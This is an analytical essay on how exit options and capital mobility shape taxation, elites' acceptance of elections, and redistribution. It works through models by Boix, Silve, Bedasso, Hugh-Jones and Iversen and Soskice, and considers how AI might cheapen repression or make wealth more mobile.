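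Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, studied the temptation to cheat among governments in a federation, using a common market as the example. Each member wants to sell freely to the others while protecting its own industries. Members cannot see exactly who is cheating, so when things look bad enough, they all retaliate by cooperating less for a while. This hurts the governments that retaliate as well as the cheats.

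If nobody can leave, members put up with retaliation for cheating, and fear of it keeps cheating low. In Bednar's numerical example, three governments face a penalty of 2, and each holds back a ninth of its full contribution. Cheating varies inversely with the penalty, so a penalty of 1 would raise that share to two ninths. A member with somewhere else to go may leave when the retaliation starts. The others know this and have to settle for milder penalties, so everyone cheats more.

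The damage depends on how good the alternative is. A very poor one changes nothing, because no member would take it even during retaliation. If leaving is slightly better than enduring the worst retaliation, the union survives with weaker penalties and every member is worse off. If leaving is better still, but worse than a union that works well, the union breaks up and every member loses. Members gain only if leaving beats the best the union could offer. In the game between a government and a citizen, by contrast, a better exit option (a higher E) never hurt the group that had it.

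Bednar advises members with a mediocre alternative to agree that anyone who leaves will lose as much as possible. The model concerns governments inside a federation, but a tax agreement has the same weakness. A small country that could earn a modest income by undercutting other countries' tax rates might gain more from a common rate that everyone kept to. It might still leave at the first round of retaliation, so the other members would have to allow for that when choosing penalties.

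### When the people who can leave also rule

Tax competition sets governments against owners, but in many countries the two groups overlap. *Democratic spillovers* (Silve, 2015) models two countries in which a ruling elite taxes production and keeps the proceeds. These taxes include bribes and violations of property rights. Anyone who inherits enough can pay a fixed price to join the elite.

The tax that elite members set also discourages production from their own capital in the country. This leads them to choose a lower rate, and a broad elite chooses a lower rate than a narrow one because it has fewer outsiders to take from. If production shrinks as in the formula above, Silve's condition gives the elite a best rate of z/(z + e), where z is the share of people outside the elite. With e = 1, an elite of half the population would choose 33 per cent and an elite of one tenth would choose 47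 per cent.

When everyone can move capital abroad, the foreign tax rate and the cost of moving limit what the elite can take. If the foreign rate is 20 per cent and moving costs an owner 10 per cent of the income from the capital, the owner would keep 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, by moving. The elite at home therefore cannot tax that income at more than 28 per cent without losing the capital. Ordinary owners keep more of their income and leave more to their children, some of whom can then afford to join the elite. Power spreads to more people as a result, which is close to the political scientist Carles Boix's claim that mobile wealth makes the rich readier to accept elections.

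Silve gets the opposite result when only the elite can move its capital. Its members move their wealth abroad, pay the lower foreign rate, and avoid the tax they set at home. They then tax everyone else at the rate that raises the most revenue, which is 1/(1 + e), or 50 per cent here. This is the same rate that limits a government taxing mobile owners. Everyone else has less to leave to their children, so fewer of those children can buy their way into the elite, and the elite's position strengthens.

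In this example most of the harm comes from the masses being unable to move their money. An elite of one tenth of the population would set a tax rate of 47 per cent if nobody could move money, 50 per cent if only the elite could, and 28 per cent if everyone could. At least in the model, a government that wanted to protect its people from such rulers would do more by helping ordinary savers move their money than by stopping the elite from moving theirs.

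The elite of a large country needs somewhere to put its wealth, and a small neighbour can gain by offering a low tax rate, because a small share of the large country's fortunes is worth more than anything the neighbour could raise at home. Silve therefore calls tax havens "the inevitable companions of large countries where the masses are captive". The elite would stop ordinary people from using the haven but keep using it themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Silve doubts that even the most advanced democracies would seriously threaten havens, since their own elites profit from them, and puts more hope in independent courts and civil society.

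The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the elite can move its money at no cost and that the masses cannot move theirs at all. Silve expects evasion to be costly in democracies with a strong civil society. The effect on inequality is also unclear, because larger takings can support a larger elite. As evidence, Silve cites preliminary research suggesting that Africa, where capital is scarce, may be a net creditor to the rest of the world. This would be expected if rulers kept their money abroad, but ordinary savers moving theirs to escape bad government would produce a similar pattern.

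### What AI might change

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, and workers move less readily than money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on earnings to matter less as the labour share falls. Governments would then have to collect more from consumption or from capital, which responds more strongly to taxes than work does. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that without international cooperation, tax havens and creative accounting inside multinational technology companies would make many taxes on capital ineffective. The paper also describes futures in which some essential tasks still need people. In those futures, labour keeps a large share of income and governments keep a tax base that mostly does not move abroad.

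The new income may also come from assets that are unusually easy to move. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts physical machines with AI, which is intangible, mobile and embedded in many different services. A company can transfer ownership of software to a foreign subsidiary without shipping anything.

Shares in AI companies are also hard to tax when outsiders cannot value them, a problem Smith would have recognised. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. They link the rise to technology whose worth outsiders struggle to judge. They argue that if AI and robots could do all work, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

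Everyone else would be much less mobile. Among the poorest half of Americans, about half of wealth is in real estate, typically their own homes, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no stock in 2022. Silve's description of the masses as captive exaggerates their immobility.

Employees also make it harder for a firm to move. A company with 2,000 local staff has to replace them or persuade them to come, while one that runs on software and 50 people can move abroad in a few weeks. By reducing the staff a company needs, AI would raise the owners' E. But Smith's warning was partly about the jobs that would leave with the capital, and the smaller company takes few jobs with it. If it was also paying little tax, the government has hardly any reason to keep it, and in the game a government with L below 1 lets the group go. Owners' threats to leave would be most effective in a country that already depended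 on a few AI companies for much of its tax revenue, because it would lose that revenue even if few jobs went with them.

Some sources of income cannot leave. Korinek and Lockwood list unimproved land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and certain datasets that nobody can replicate. Taxing the income from these does not reduce their supply, so e is close to zero and the best rate is close to 100 per cent. But it is hard to tell which things are fixed in supply. More rare earth deposits may turn up if someone invests in looking for them, and a heavy tax would discourage the search.

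Governments could also tax companies where their customers are. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* discusses a proposal to base companies' payments into a public fund on their domestic sales. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a simulation to examine the objection that a domestic tax just sends AI offshore. It concludes that the objection applies to an American tax on AI providers, which could move their computing elsewhere, but not to a country that imports AI services and taxes the value recognised there. In that case, a provider could escape the tax only by giving up the customers. Taxes of this kind reach a company's income but not the fortune of an owner who has moved abroad, unless the owner's new country cooperates.

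The formula and the models concern how much a government can collect, not what owners will do with the money they keep. An owner who pays 20 per cent in tax may give away half of the rest or none of it, and one who has moved to a haven may still pay for hospitals back home. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this in their forecast, which assumes that the rich "do not become unprecedentedly philanthropic".

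## The view that the chance to leave restrains governments and makes the rich accept elections

Owners who can take their wealth elsewhere have less to fear from voters who would tax it than owners who cannot, so they may let an election happen. On this view, the mobility that limits taxes also helps explain why the rich accepted democracy, and it makes governments treat people better even where nobody votes. Boix's *Democracy and inequality* (2001) gave the argument about elections its standard form, a game between social classes, which Boix expanded into the book *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003).

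### Paying the tax or preventing the vote

Suppose a government taxes all income at one rate and pays the revenue out in equal shares. If the average income is 50 and the rate is 30 per cent, everyone receives 15. Someone who earns 20 pays 6 and gains 9, while someone who earns 200 pays 60 and loses 45. Under majority rule, the winning rate is the one preferred by the median voter, who earns more than half of voters and less than the other half. A few very large incomes usually pull the average above the median, so the median voter wants some tax.

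A rate one point higher costs the median voter 1 per cent of their own income. It brings them 1 per cent of the average income, minus whatever the government loses because taxpayers work less, invest less or leave. Let m be the median income as a fraction of the average, and let e measure, as before, how strongly the tax base reacts. In the usual version of this model, the gain and the cost balance at

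t = (1 − m) / (1 − m + e)

If the median voter earns half the average income (m = 0.5) and e is 0.5, voters choose a tax rate of 50 per cent. In a more equal country, where m is 0.9 and e is unchanged, the rate is 17 per cent. If m is 0.5 but owners can move easily and e is 4, it is 11 per cent. If e is 0, voters would take everything. This is why Boix expects taxes close to confiscation where wealth consists of plantations or mines, which owners cannot move.

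The rich can foresee this rate before anyone votes. They compare what it would cost them with the cost of keeping everyone else from voting, which includes soldiers, police and lost trade. Suppose, for illustration, that the rich hold 100, repression costs 15, and voters would take 40 if the wealth were fixed and 10 if it were mobile.

| Where the wealth is | The rich keep, if they repress | The rich keep, if they accept elections | Their choice | Everyone else gets |
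|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and mines | 85 | 60 | Repress | No vote, no transfers |
| Mobile capital | 85 | 90 | Accept elections | The vote and 10 |

When wealth is mobile, everyone else gains the vote but collects 30 less than the 40 voters could have taken from fixed wealth. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on where the country starts. In a dictatorship of landowners, they would not have received the 40, so mobility brings them the vote and an extra 10. In a country whose elections were already safe, voters were receiving the 40, so they lose 30. Most of today's rich countries are closer to the second case. Boix thought the model could explain why capital mobility, new democracies and disappointment with democracy had all spread at the same time.

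People may also fight back. Repression then costs the rich 15 whether they win or lose, but they avoid the tax only if they win. If their wealth is fixed and the odds are even, repression saves them 20 in tax on average, so they still choose it. If they expected to win only one time in three, it would save them about 13, and they would accept elections. Owners of mobile wealth would save only 10 even if they were certain to win.

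The full game also has a middle class, and the rich can offer it the vote in return for help against the poor. In the model, the middle class always accepts because it does not want to share the proceeds with poorer people. Boix sees this pattern in nineteenth-century Europe, where men of property elected the parliaments. The poor got the vote only once they had the means to make excluding them difficult.

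A revolution can end landlords' opposition to elections, because the new owners can split farmland into small farms without losing much output. A mine or an oil field produces most as a single operation, so somebody has to run it. Boix expects those managers to become the new owners and to fear a vote for the same reasons the old owners did.

### Tests on countries and stock markets

Boix tested the model on about 50 countries, mostly between 1965 and 1990, by looking at how many of the previous five years each had spent as a democracy. Higher inequality considerably lowered the estimated chance of a stable democracy. In a country with an income of $2,000 per person (in 1985 prices), that chance was 49 per cent with a Gini coefficient of 0.2 and 29 per cent with one of 0.7. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has all the income.

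The evidence on mobility was much weaker. No data measured it directly, so Boix used the concentration of production in a few sectors and the share of oil in a country's exports as stand-ins. Moving from no oil exports to only oil exports lowered the democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.12. Concentration had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only when tested jointly with oil. Oil exporters may also be less democratic for reasons unrelated to whether wealth can move.

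The 2003 book used longer records, which run from 1850 to 1990 in *Empirical Evidence* (Boix, 2015), the online edition of one of its chapters. *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* (Hugh-Jones, 2010) reports that the book found democracy more likely to break down in countries with more fixed assets, measured by agriculture's share of the economy. But dictatorships in such countries were no less likely to become democracies. On this evidence, mobile wealth makes the rich less inclined to abolish elections, but it is unclear whether it makes them more willing to introduce them.

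Freeman and Quinn (2012), in *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered*, found that since the Second World War, unequal autocracies with open financial systems were more likely to become democratic than those with closed ones. They suggest that rich people who can hold assets all over the world have less at stake in any one country's politics and are worse at organising against change. However, a regime preparing to loosen its political grip may open its financial system at about the same time, in which case openness would be a sign of reform rather than its cause.

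The economist Max Miller studied 90 countries over 200 years and found that investors demanded a much higher return for holding a country's shares before and during a move to democracy (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Who values democracy?*, 2026). The increase was about as large as in a financial crisis. Miller uses the Catholic Church's turn towards supporting democracy as an outside event to argue that democratisation caused the rise. The investors were right to worry, because successful democratisations were followed by a larger public sector, lower income inequality and a higher labour share.

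This supports Boix's premise that owners see the vote as a threat to their wealth. It also suggests that being able to leave reassures them only partly. An investor can sell shares in a day, but the price already reflects the coming election because the company's factories are staying where they are. In Miller's estimates, lower inequality and higher taxes account for only about half of the effect, and the rest comes from more business competition and more equal public spending. If elections would cost the mobile owners in the example another 10 through lost privileges, their total loss would be 20, and they would repress after all.

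### South Africa's transition

South Africa is a hard case for theories in which equality comes before democracy. It was one of the world's most unequal countries when it held its first election open to all races in 1994, and it has had no coup since. Bedasso (2014), in *Political transition in a small open economy*, explains this by adding capital flight to a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their model, elites who dislike a democracy's taxes can stage a coup. In Bedasso's version, they can send their money abroad instead, though they lose whatever they cannot move.

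The kind of democracy that follows depends on how much the rich would lose by leaving. Imagine an owner with 100, of which 50 is in a mine that can't be moved, facing a tax of 40. Leaving would cost more than paying, so voters can charge the full 40. If only 30 were in the mine, the owner would leave rather than pay 40, and voters could prevent that by asking for less than 30. If only 5 were in the mine, voters might be unable to offer enough to keep the owner. Capital can leave only when conditions abroad allow it, and voters have no reason to keep taxes low at other times. The commitment problem here is that the majority can't make a believable promise to keep taxes low. An owner who expects to pay the full 40 in half of all future years will take the first chance to leave, whatever voters promise today.

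High inequality can also lead voters to reject the bargain, because very poor voters may prefer seizing a mine to collecting a modest tax from an owner who stays. Bedasso therefore expects a peaceful settlement where wealth is partly mobile and inequality is not too extreme. Under those conditions, elites may choose elections even if they could have calmed the country with handouts, which is a stronger result than Boix's.

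Bedasso argues that South Africa moved into this range over several decades. The National Party introduced apartheid in 1948, when capital was less mobile worldwide than at any time since the mid-nineteenth century, and much white wealth was in mines and farms. Finance and related industries grew quickly from the 1960s. By the early 1970s their yearly output was worth nearly half the capital invested in mining and agriculture, and business leaders had begun to talk about reform. White South Africans had also acquired education they could use elsewhere. By the 1980s money was moving across borders much more easily.

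Repression was meanwhile becoming harder to sustain. After police killed 69 protesters at Sharpeville in 1960, Afrikaner companies were ready to buy the assets of any foreign investors who were scared off, so the government could carry on with little economic damage. After the Soweto uprising of 1976, it faced sanctions and a slower world economy in which losing foreign investment hurt more. By then far more black South Africans had been to school, which Bedasso thinks made them better able to organise.

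The feared exodus did not follow the 1994 election. The share of South African graduates living in rich countries abroad fell from about 18 per cent in 1980 to about 5 per cent in 1995, though it had risen to 12 per cent by 2010. The new government did not confiscate property outright or introduce a wealth tax, and income inequality increased. Bedasso interprets this as a bargain in which the majority got the vote and the elite kept most of its wealth because it could have left.

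The view that white South Africans accepted elections because they could move money abroad fits the timing well, but so do other explanations. Some scholars credit a federal constitution that protected white economic interests, and others credit a narrowing of income gaps after the 1970s. The governing party might have kept taxes moderate for its own reasons rather than for fear that capital would leave, and the records could not show which. The measure of mobility is also rough, since it compares one industry's yearly output with other industries' accumulated capital. The rising cost of repression would have pushed the regime towards elections even if no white South African had been able to move money abroad.

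### The case for exit as a principle

Some writers value exit regardless of its effect on elections. In a passage from 1776 that Hugh-Jones quotes, the historian Edward Gibbon thought Europe's division into independent states was good for liberty, because anyone who displeased a tyrant could find "a secure refuge" across the border.

The economist Charles Tiebout made a similar case for local government in 1956. Voting is a poor way to find out what people want from a government, since nobody pays separately for the park or the school they vote for. But if a region has many towns with different taxes and services, families can move to the one that suits them. Their choices reveal what they value, as a shopper's purchases do, and a town that taxes heavily and provides little will lose residents. Moving also lets people who want different things all get them, whereas an election leaves the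 losing side with the winners' choice.

More recent proposals would create new places to move to. Supporters of charter cities want governments to set aside land for new settlements with their own rules. In *The Network State* (2022), the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes that communities form online first, buy land together in scattered places and eventually seek recognition as states. Nobody would have to persuade a majority in their existing country, and anyone who disliked the result could leave. Private zones with partly separate laws already exist, although the host country can try to cancel those laws.

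The strongest argument for this view is that it does not rely on good rulers. Hugh-Jones models a selfish ruler who can take everything above what citizens would get by leaving. If a country produces 100 and its people could get 30 elsewhere, the ruler takes 70. If they could get 80, the ruler can take only 20. Ordinary people benefit even without a vote. Hugh-Jones gives the example of Singapore, where Lee Kuan Yew governed a small trading port whose workers and investors could leave fairly easily, so he had to build up the economy to gain anything from it. Suharto governed Indonesia, which was much harder to leave, and embezzled on a huge scale.

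But the same model implies that exit can replace elections instead of bringing them about. Throwing out the selfish ruler is worth up to 70 to citizens who cannot leave but only 20 to those who can, so people who can leave have less reason to struggle for the vote, and their ruler has less reason to refuse it. Hugh-Jones therefore predicts fewer political changes in both directions. To test this, Hugh-Jones used neighbouring countries' openness to foreign capital, since a regime has less control over its neighbours' rules than over its own. A large increase in the neighbours' openness made a democracy about a third as likely to collapse. It also made a dictatorship about three quarters as likely to turn democratic, but that result was weak and disappeared after allowing for fixed differences between countries.

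Very easy exit can also make a bad ruler worse. A ruler who could keep almost nothing by governing well may prefer to grab what is there now. Hugh-Jones suggests the example of Zimbabwe, where the government seized farms and debased the currency while an estimated 3.4 million people left.

### Most people cannot leave

The easier it is for people to leave, the more exit protects them, and most people find it hard to leave. They need a job in the new place, a country that will admit them, and the money to move. They may have elderly parents, or speak only the local language. A town can't stop an American family from moving in, but a country can turn away almost anyone, and a network state could choose its members. Tiebout's model assumed that everyone lived on dividends and so didn't have to live near their work, which is roughly true of owners but far from true of workers.

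A government competing for people who can leave will look after them first. It might offer investors low taxes and fast courts, and pay for these by spending less on everyone else. If the law allowed unequal treatment, the selfish ruler in the last example would take 20 from citizens who could get 80 elsewhere and 70 from those who could get 30. Defenders of exit can answer that the remedy is to make leaving easier for the poor, for example by opening borders or building new cities that admit them. Silve's result about ordinary savers supports this answer, and it is fair in principle, but rich countries have been far more willing to admit foreign money than foreign workers.

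Mobile owners also don't necessarily defend the institutions that others depend on. *The Escape from Institution-Building in a Globalized World* (2017) argues that Russian businesses made up for weak institutions at home by using foreign ones, and that this held back the rule of law in Russia. *Why aren't the Rich fighting against Autocracy (anymore)?*, a blog post from The Price of Power, extends the argument to Hungary, Turkey and the United States. Owners who can use tax havens with strong courts and international treaties can rely on the rule of law abroad, so they have less reason to fight for it at home.

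This is compatible with Boix's model, in which the mobile rich accept elections only because stopping elections would cost them more than it would save. They would not pay 15 to defend elections either, since they would save 10 if someone else abolished the vote at no cost to them.

### When repression gets cheaper

All of this evidence comes from a time when repression required many people. AI may reduce that need, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. In the example, the rich accept elections whenever repression costs more than voters would take, so even those with mobile wealth would stop accepting elections if the cost of repression fell below 10.

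| Cost of repression | Voters would take 40 (fixed wealth) | Voters would take 10 (mobile wealth) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Elections | Elections |
| 15 | Repression | Elections |
| 7 | Repression | Repression |

If repression costs 7, the rich keep 93 by repressing and 90 by accepting elections. When they repress, everyone else loses the vote and the 10 they would have received under elections. The rich gain only 3 by repressing, but nothing in the model makes them give that up for the sake of other people's rights.

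AI might also change who would win a fight. Suppose people would resist repression, and the rich expect to win half the time. Repression then saves the rich 5 on average and costs them 7, so they let the elections go ahead. If better surveillance and weapons raised their chance of winning to nine in ten, repression would save them 9 on average while still costing 7, and they would repress.

Elections cost the owners more as their wealth grows. If their wealth rose from 100 to 1,000 and voters still took a tenth, the owners would lose 100 instead of 10. In the past, the cost of repression tended to rise with the economy, because guards and officials expected higher wages as other people's pay went up. If software did their work, the cost of repression might stay near 7 while the cost of elections grew tenfold.

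One reason elections might continue is that AI may make wealth more mobile as well as making repression cheaper. If voters could take only 4, the rich would not gain by spending 7 to stop them. People would keep the vote, but it would bring them less and less income. If owners could leave at almost no loss, they might go as soon as they could, as in Bedasso's model, whatever tax rate voters offered. Wealth in data centres and power plants would be harder to move, more like wealth in mines, so its owners would have more reason to prevent a vote.

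Police and soldiers are only part of the cost of repression. In South Africa, much of it came from sanctions and lost investment. Suppose that repression originally costs 15, of which guards and informers account for 10 and foreign reactions for 5. If AI cut the cost of guards and informers to 2, the total would be 7, less than voters would take, and the owners would repress. If guards and informers originally cost 5 and foreign reactions 10, cutting the cost of guards and informers to 1 would leave a total of 11, more than voters would take, and elections would survive. Other governments could therefore protect elections by keeping the penalty for ending them above what voters would take, if they were willing to give up trade with a country that might be supplying their AI.

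In Boix's game the rich also run the state, so they decide whether to allow an election based on their own gains and losses. Elsewhere, rulers control the police, and a ruler who wants to stay in office may be willing to pay much more than 7 to avoid an election. Mobile owners could object, but they would save 10 without an election and could leave if the ruler later turned on them.

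## The view that voters and states will keep enough power to share the gains

In rich democracies, voters can remove a government that ignores them, and governments tax the rich to support people who do no paid work. Some people expect both practices to continue after employers no longer need workers.

### Elections and the losers from new technology

In the game described earlier, the rich decided whether to allow elections. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, considers countries that already have them. If a new technology harms many voters, a party can win office by offering to help them, and a government that does nothing may lose it. Governments therefore have a reason to retrain workers, pay compensation or even block the technology. If the help works, fewer people turn against democracy. Boix calls this "re-equilibration". Dictatorships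 lack this process because their rulers do not lose office for neglecting people whom machines have replaced.

Boix expects this to work only if the shock is not too abrupt or too large and politicians answer to the public rather than to particular donors or industries. Politicians have an incentive to act only when the harm reaches the voters who decide elections.

Boix wrote the chapter in July 2021, sixteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and thought the most likely outcome was "quasi-automation", in which machines would replace unskilled and semi-skilled workers but firms would still need highly educated ones. He relied on a study by Frey and Osborne, who rated the jobs of drivers, clerks and production workers as easy to automate and jobs that involve developing new ideas as hard. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests instead that AI may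 affect nonroutine jobs in particular, though it also shows that forecasts for particular occupations differ widely. Boix also described a second scenario, full automation, in which highly educated workers lose along with everyone else and only the owners of capital gain.

The last wave of technology gives mixed evidence that democratic politics will adjust to share the gains again. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) provides much of this evidence. Output per hour in the United States doubled between 1975 and 2016 while median earnings stayed flat, yet mainstream parties in North America and Europe hardly changed their message. Voters punished them. These parties won the votes of 70 per cent of western Europe's electorate until 1970, but only 45 per cent by 2010. *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026), which discusses a new book by Acemoglu, includes a similar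 complaint that politicians abandoned the economic priorities of less educated people.

Defenders of the view can reply that governments chose badly and could choose better. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI's Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions That Govern Its Use* makes this argument about the damage that Chinese imports did to American workers, and predicts that AI will do similar damage only if the same institutions fail again. Boix also finds little evidence that any rich country has stopped being a democracy. On this record, elections can survive decades in which the losers get little help, so keeping elections does not guarantee them a share of the income.

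Parties also need to believe that voters care about AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. They concluded that politicising AI makes it less useful for mobilising people. AI may now be becoming more polarising. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) compared how likely supporters of the two main American parties thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. They found no clear difference between the parties through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026.

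### Why rich countries might bear redistribution more easily

Boix's other reason for optimism is that democracy has been very safe in rich countries. Between 1800 and 2007, democracies broke down 69 times. Half of those breakdowns were in countries with a yearly income per person below $2,500, and none were in countries above $10,000. Boix also cites research, covering every sovereign country since 1900, which found that high development cancels the harm that inequality does to democratic stability.

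The proposed explanation, that the rich mind taxes less as they get richer because extra money matters less to them, is incomplete. In the earlier example, owners whose wealth had grown to 1,000 could keep 993 by repressing voters or 900 by accepting elections. They would still prefer the extra 93, however little it matters to them. They would accept elections only if repression also put them at risk of something worse than a tax, such as being overthrown.

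Suppose an owner's satisfaction is 1 − 10/y, where y is income, so each extra unit of income adds less satisfaction than the one before. Elections would cost the owner a fifth of that income. Repression would cost nothing if it succeeded, but if the regime fell, the owner would be left with an income of 40.

| Owner's income | Satisfaction now | After the tax | After being overthrown | Highest risk of overthrow the owner would accept |
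|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.9875 | 0.75 | about 1 in 100 |

The richer owner is much more cautious, as Boix's argument requires. But if better surveillance cut the risk of overthrow to 1 in 200, the richer owner would choose repression too. Boix expected AI to strengthen already authoritarian governments, but expected laws and civil society to prevent the worst abuses in established democracies.

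The historical record has another weakness. In Boix's 2023 data, covering 1900 to 2017, the few rich dictatorships are mostly oil exporters. Rich democracies may have stayed democratic because they became rich through their people's work, and a country that became rich through AI might be more like the oil exporters.

Boix is much less hopeful about poorer countries. Since the 1970s, several have grown by using cheap labour to make goods for richer ones. A factory run by robots gains nothing from cheap labour, so its owners could move it back near their customers. The poorer country would lose jobs and tax revenue just when more of its people needed help. Boix suggests that rich countries should gradually open their borders, because migration may become the main way for people in poorer countries to escape poverty.

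### Support for people who do not work

Trammell and Ho point out that almost every developed country makes large payments to groups whose labour is in little demand, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the old. They conclude that a society could support people who produce nothing for as long as it liked.

How a country treats old people is an imperfect guide to how it would treat workers replaced by AI. Pensions have several possible explanations, and each implies something different about how those workers would fare.

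| Why taxpayers might support the old | Would it cover workers who lose their jobs to AI? | Would it cover their children, who may never have a job? |
|---|---|---|
| The old paid in while they worked | Yes | No |
| Taxpayers may need the same help later | Yes, while taxpayers fear for their own jobs | Only if taxpayers could still become poor |
| The old vote in large numbers | Yes, if elections still decide taxes | Yes, on the same condition |
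| Taxpayers care about people in need | Yes | Yes |

People with severe disabilities from birth may never have paid into the welfare system, and they are too few to decide elections. Support for them suggests that concern for people in need has some effect. But this support costs much less than pensions, so most welfare spending probably has other explanations, such as recipients' past contributions and voting power. Boix argues that successful welfare states rest on sharing risks rather than pure redistribution, and warns that voters with permanent jobs might turn against a universal basic income.

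If shared risk is the main reason people support payments to the unemployed, support should be strongest while AI is still replacing people. An accountant who may lose a job next year has a good reason to vote for generous payments. Once it is clear who owns the machines, wealthy owners have little reason to fear unemployment, so payments would depend on sympathy and votes.

Trammell and Ho also consider why the rich would go on paying taxes. If one rich person evades taxes, the taxes of the others pay for the courts that pursue the evader. Each pays because the others' taxes would fund the same action against them.

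Suppose ten owners each owe 30 in tax, of which 2 pays for the courts, and the fine for cheating is 60. No owner gains by cheating alone. But the same threat would also enforce a tax of 2, which would pay only for the courts and leave each owner 28 better off. Mutual enforcement can therefore explain how a state collects a tax, but not why the tax is high enough to pay for pensions. Voters now have a large say in the rate. If the owners could set it among themselves, they would have a strong reason to choose 2.

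Trammell and Ho have a similar doubt. By the same logic, robot owners might all donate to everyone else because each would cooperate only with others who donated. A shock or a new deal among the wealthy could end the donations, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on them.

Even if their payments were secure, people living on stipends would have less influence than wage earners, who, as The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) argues, can withhold their labor. People on stipends would have to use their votes to get what workers now get through strikes and wage bargaining.

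### Firms that depend on skilled workers

States might keep their power because the most valuable firms cannot easily leave. Iversen and Soskice (2019), in *Democracy and Prosperity*, argue that globalisation has strengthened rich democracies. Advanced firms get most of their value from highly educated employees, who learn much of what they know from each other and can't write it all down. A rival country may be able to lure one engineer but not a whole city's network of engineers, suppliers and researchers. Investors anywhere can own these firms' shares, but the value of the shares still depends on work done in particular places.

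Evidence from western Europe challenges the prediction that owners who can leave will drive taxes down. Iversen and Soskice cite Eurostat's estimates of how much tax governments collect relative to the capital they tax. This rate rose in ten of fourteen western European countries between 1995 (or 2000, where earlier figures are missing) and 2015. It rose from 36 to 52.7 per cent in France and from 18.8 to 32.7 per cent in Sweden. The lowest rates in 2015 were 12.1 per cent in the Netherlands and 14.5 per cent in Ireland, two countries where multinational firms often report profits they earned elsewhere.

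Höpner, in *Review essay*, accepts that firms are less mobile than many people assume, but thinks Iversen and Soskice overstate how immobile they are. Research centres and headquarters rarely move, but many other operations do. A firm can also shift its profits abroad on paper without moving any staff. Within the European Union it can choose another member state's company law, and some German firms have used this to avoid giving employees seats on the supervisory board.

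In the earlier formula, anyone with a below-average income gained from a tax that paid everyone an equal share. Iversen and Soskice instead think the decisive voters see themselves as contributors to the welfare state. These voters work in the advanced sectors, or hope their children will, so they favour good universities, open competition and growth. They may choose not to compensate the poor at all. Iversen and Soskice think voters and electoral systems, rather than the power of capital, explain why governments don't redistribute more.

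The argument depends on advanced industry continuing to need many skilled people, which Iversen and Soskice call "a critical and major empirical assumption". The sociologist Harry Braverman predicted that microprocessors would reduce the need for skill, but by 2019 this had not happened in the advanced sectors. Iversen and Soskice accept that if companies could take knowledge abroad without the workers, governments and voters would lose their incentive to invest in education and research.

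If AI did the work of these employees, firms could move more easily and educated voters would have less reason to want those firms to succeed. *From human capital to asset ownership* (Tholen, 2026) links AI to falling returns on university education. Parents who supported growth because they expected their children to benefit might stop supporting it.

The effect on redistribution depends on how many people AI replaces. In a hypothetical country of 100 voters, 55 work in advanced firms or expect their children to, and 45 do not. The 55 vote for growth and low transfers. If AI replaces 3 of them, 52 remain, and the people who lost their jobs join a minority that governments can ignore. If AI replaces 15 of them, those 15 and the original 45 form a majority of 60 that can vote for large transfers. A larger shock would do more economic harm but give the people it harms more votes, much as Schoppa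 thinks a shared shock makes people easier to organise. But Boix worries that democracies cope badly with large, abrupt shocks.

The majority of 60 would still need a government able to collect the tax, and collecting it would be harder unless something other than employees kept firms from leaving.

### Owners who stay and control the rules

AI firms have recently invested heavily in assets that are hard to move, which should help voters. A company choosing a site can demand low taxes, but once it has invested, the government can raise them with less fear that the company will leave. Political scientists call this the "obsolescing bargain". How far these investments tie AI firms down depends on which assets the firms need.

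*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* makes the main reply to this view, which is that heavy fixed investment has increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, meaning control of public rules by the companies they are meant to bind. Owners who cannot leave have more to lose from an unfavorable law, so they will spend more to prevent one.

In an invented example, a government plans a tax that would take 40 million from a company. Moving abroad would cost the company 60 million, so it would stay and pay the tax. A political campaign costing 10 million has an even chance of stopping the tax, which makes it worth 20 million on average, so the company pays for it. If moving cost only 5 million, the company would lose at most 5 million, and the same campaign would be worth only 2.5 million, so the company would not pay for it. If the 40 million would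 be shared among a million households, each household would gain only 40 and have little reason to campaign for the tax.

Iversen and Soskice doubt that advanced companies can act together politically, because they compete with each other and each would rather leave the effort to the others. Their argument is convincing for an economy with thousands of firms, but a few very large AI developers would find it easier to organise, and some would have enough at stake to act alone. Developers that compete fiercely may still all want lower taxes and quicker building permits.

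In American politics, the very rich already provide a growing share of campaign money. The richest 0.01 per cent of households gave between 10 and 15 per cent of contributions in federal elections until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. Trade unions gave about as much as these households in the 1980s, but a quarter as much by 2012. Boix fears that the winners from AI could block redistribution, and even democracy, despite being a small minority of voters. These figures are better evidence of who tries to influence elections than of who succeeds, because donors do not always get the result they want.

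Companies can also influence rules after an election. AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* warns that the interests behind data centres have outsize influence over elections, approvals and the commissions that regulate utilities. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, similarly argues that lawmakers who do not understand AI ask the largest companies for help, and that those companies often end up writing the rules. Both institutes are arguing for a policy, and neither measures how often companies gain this kind of influence.

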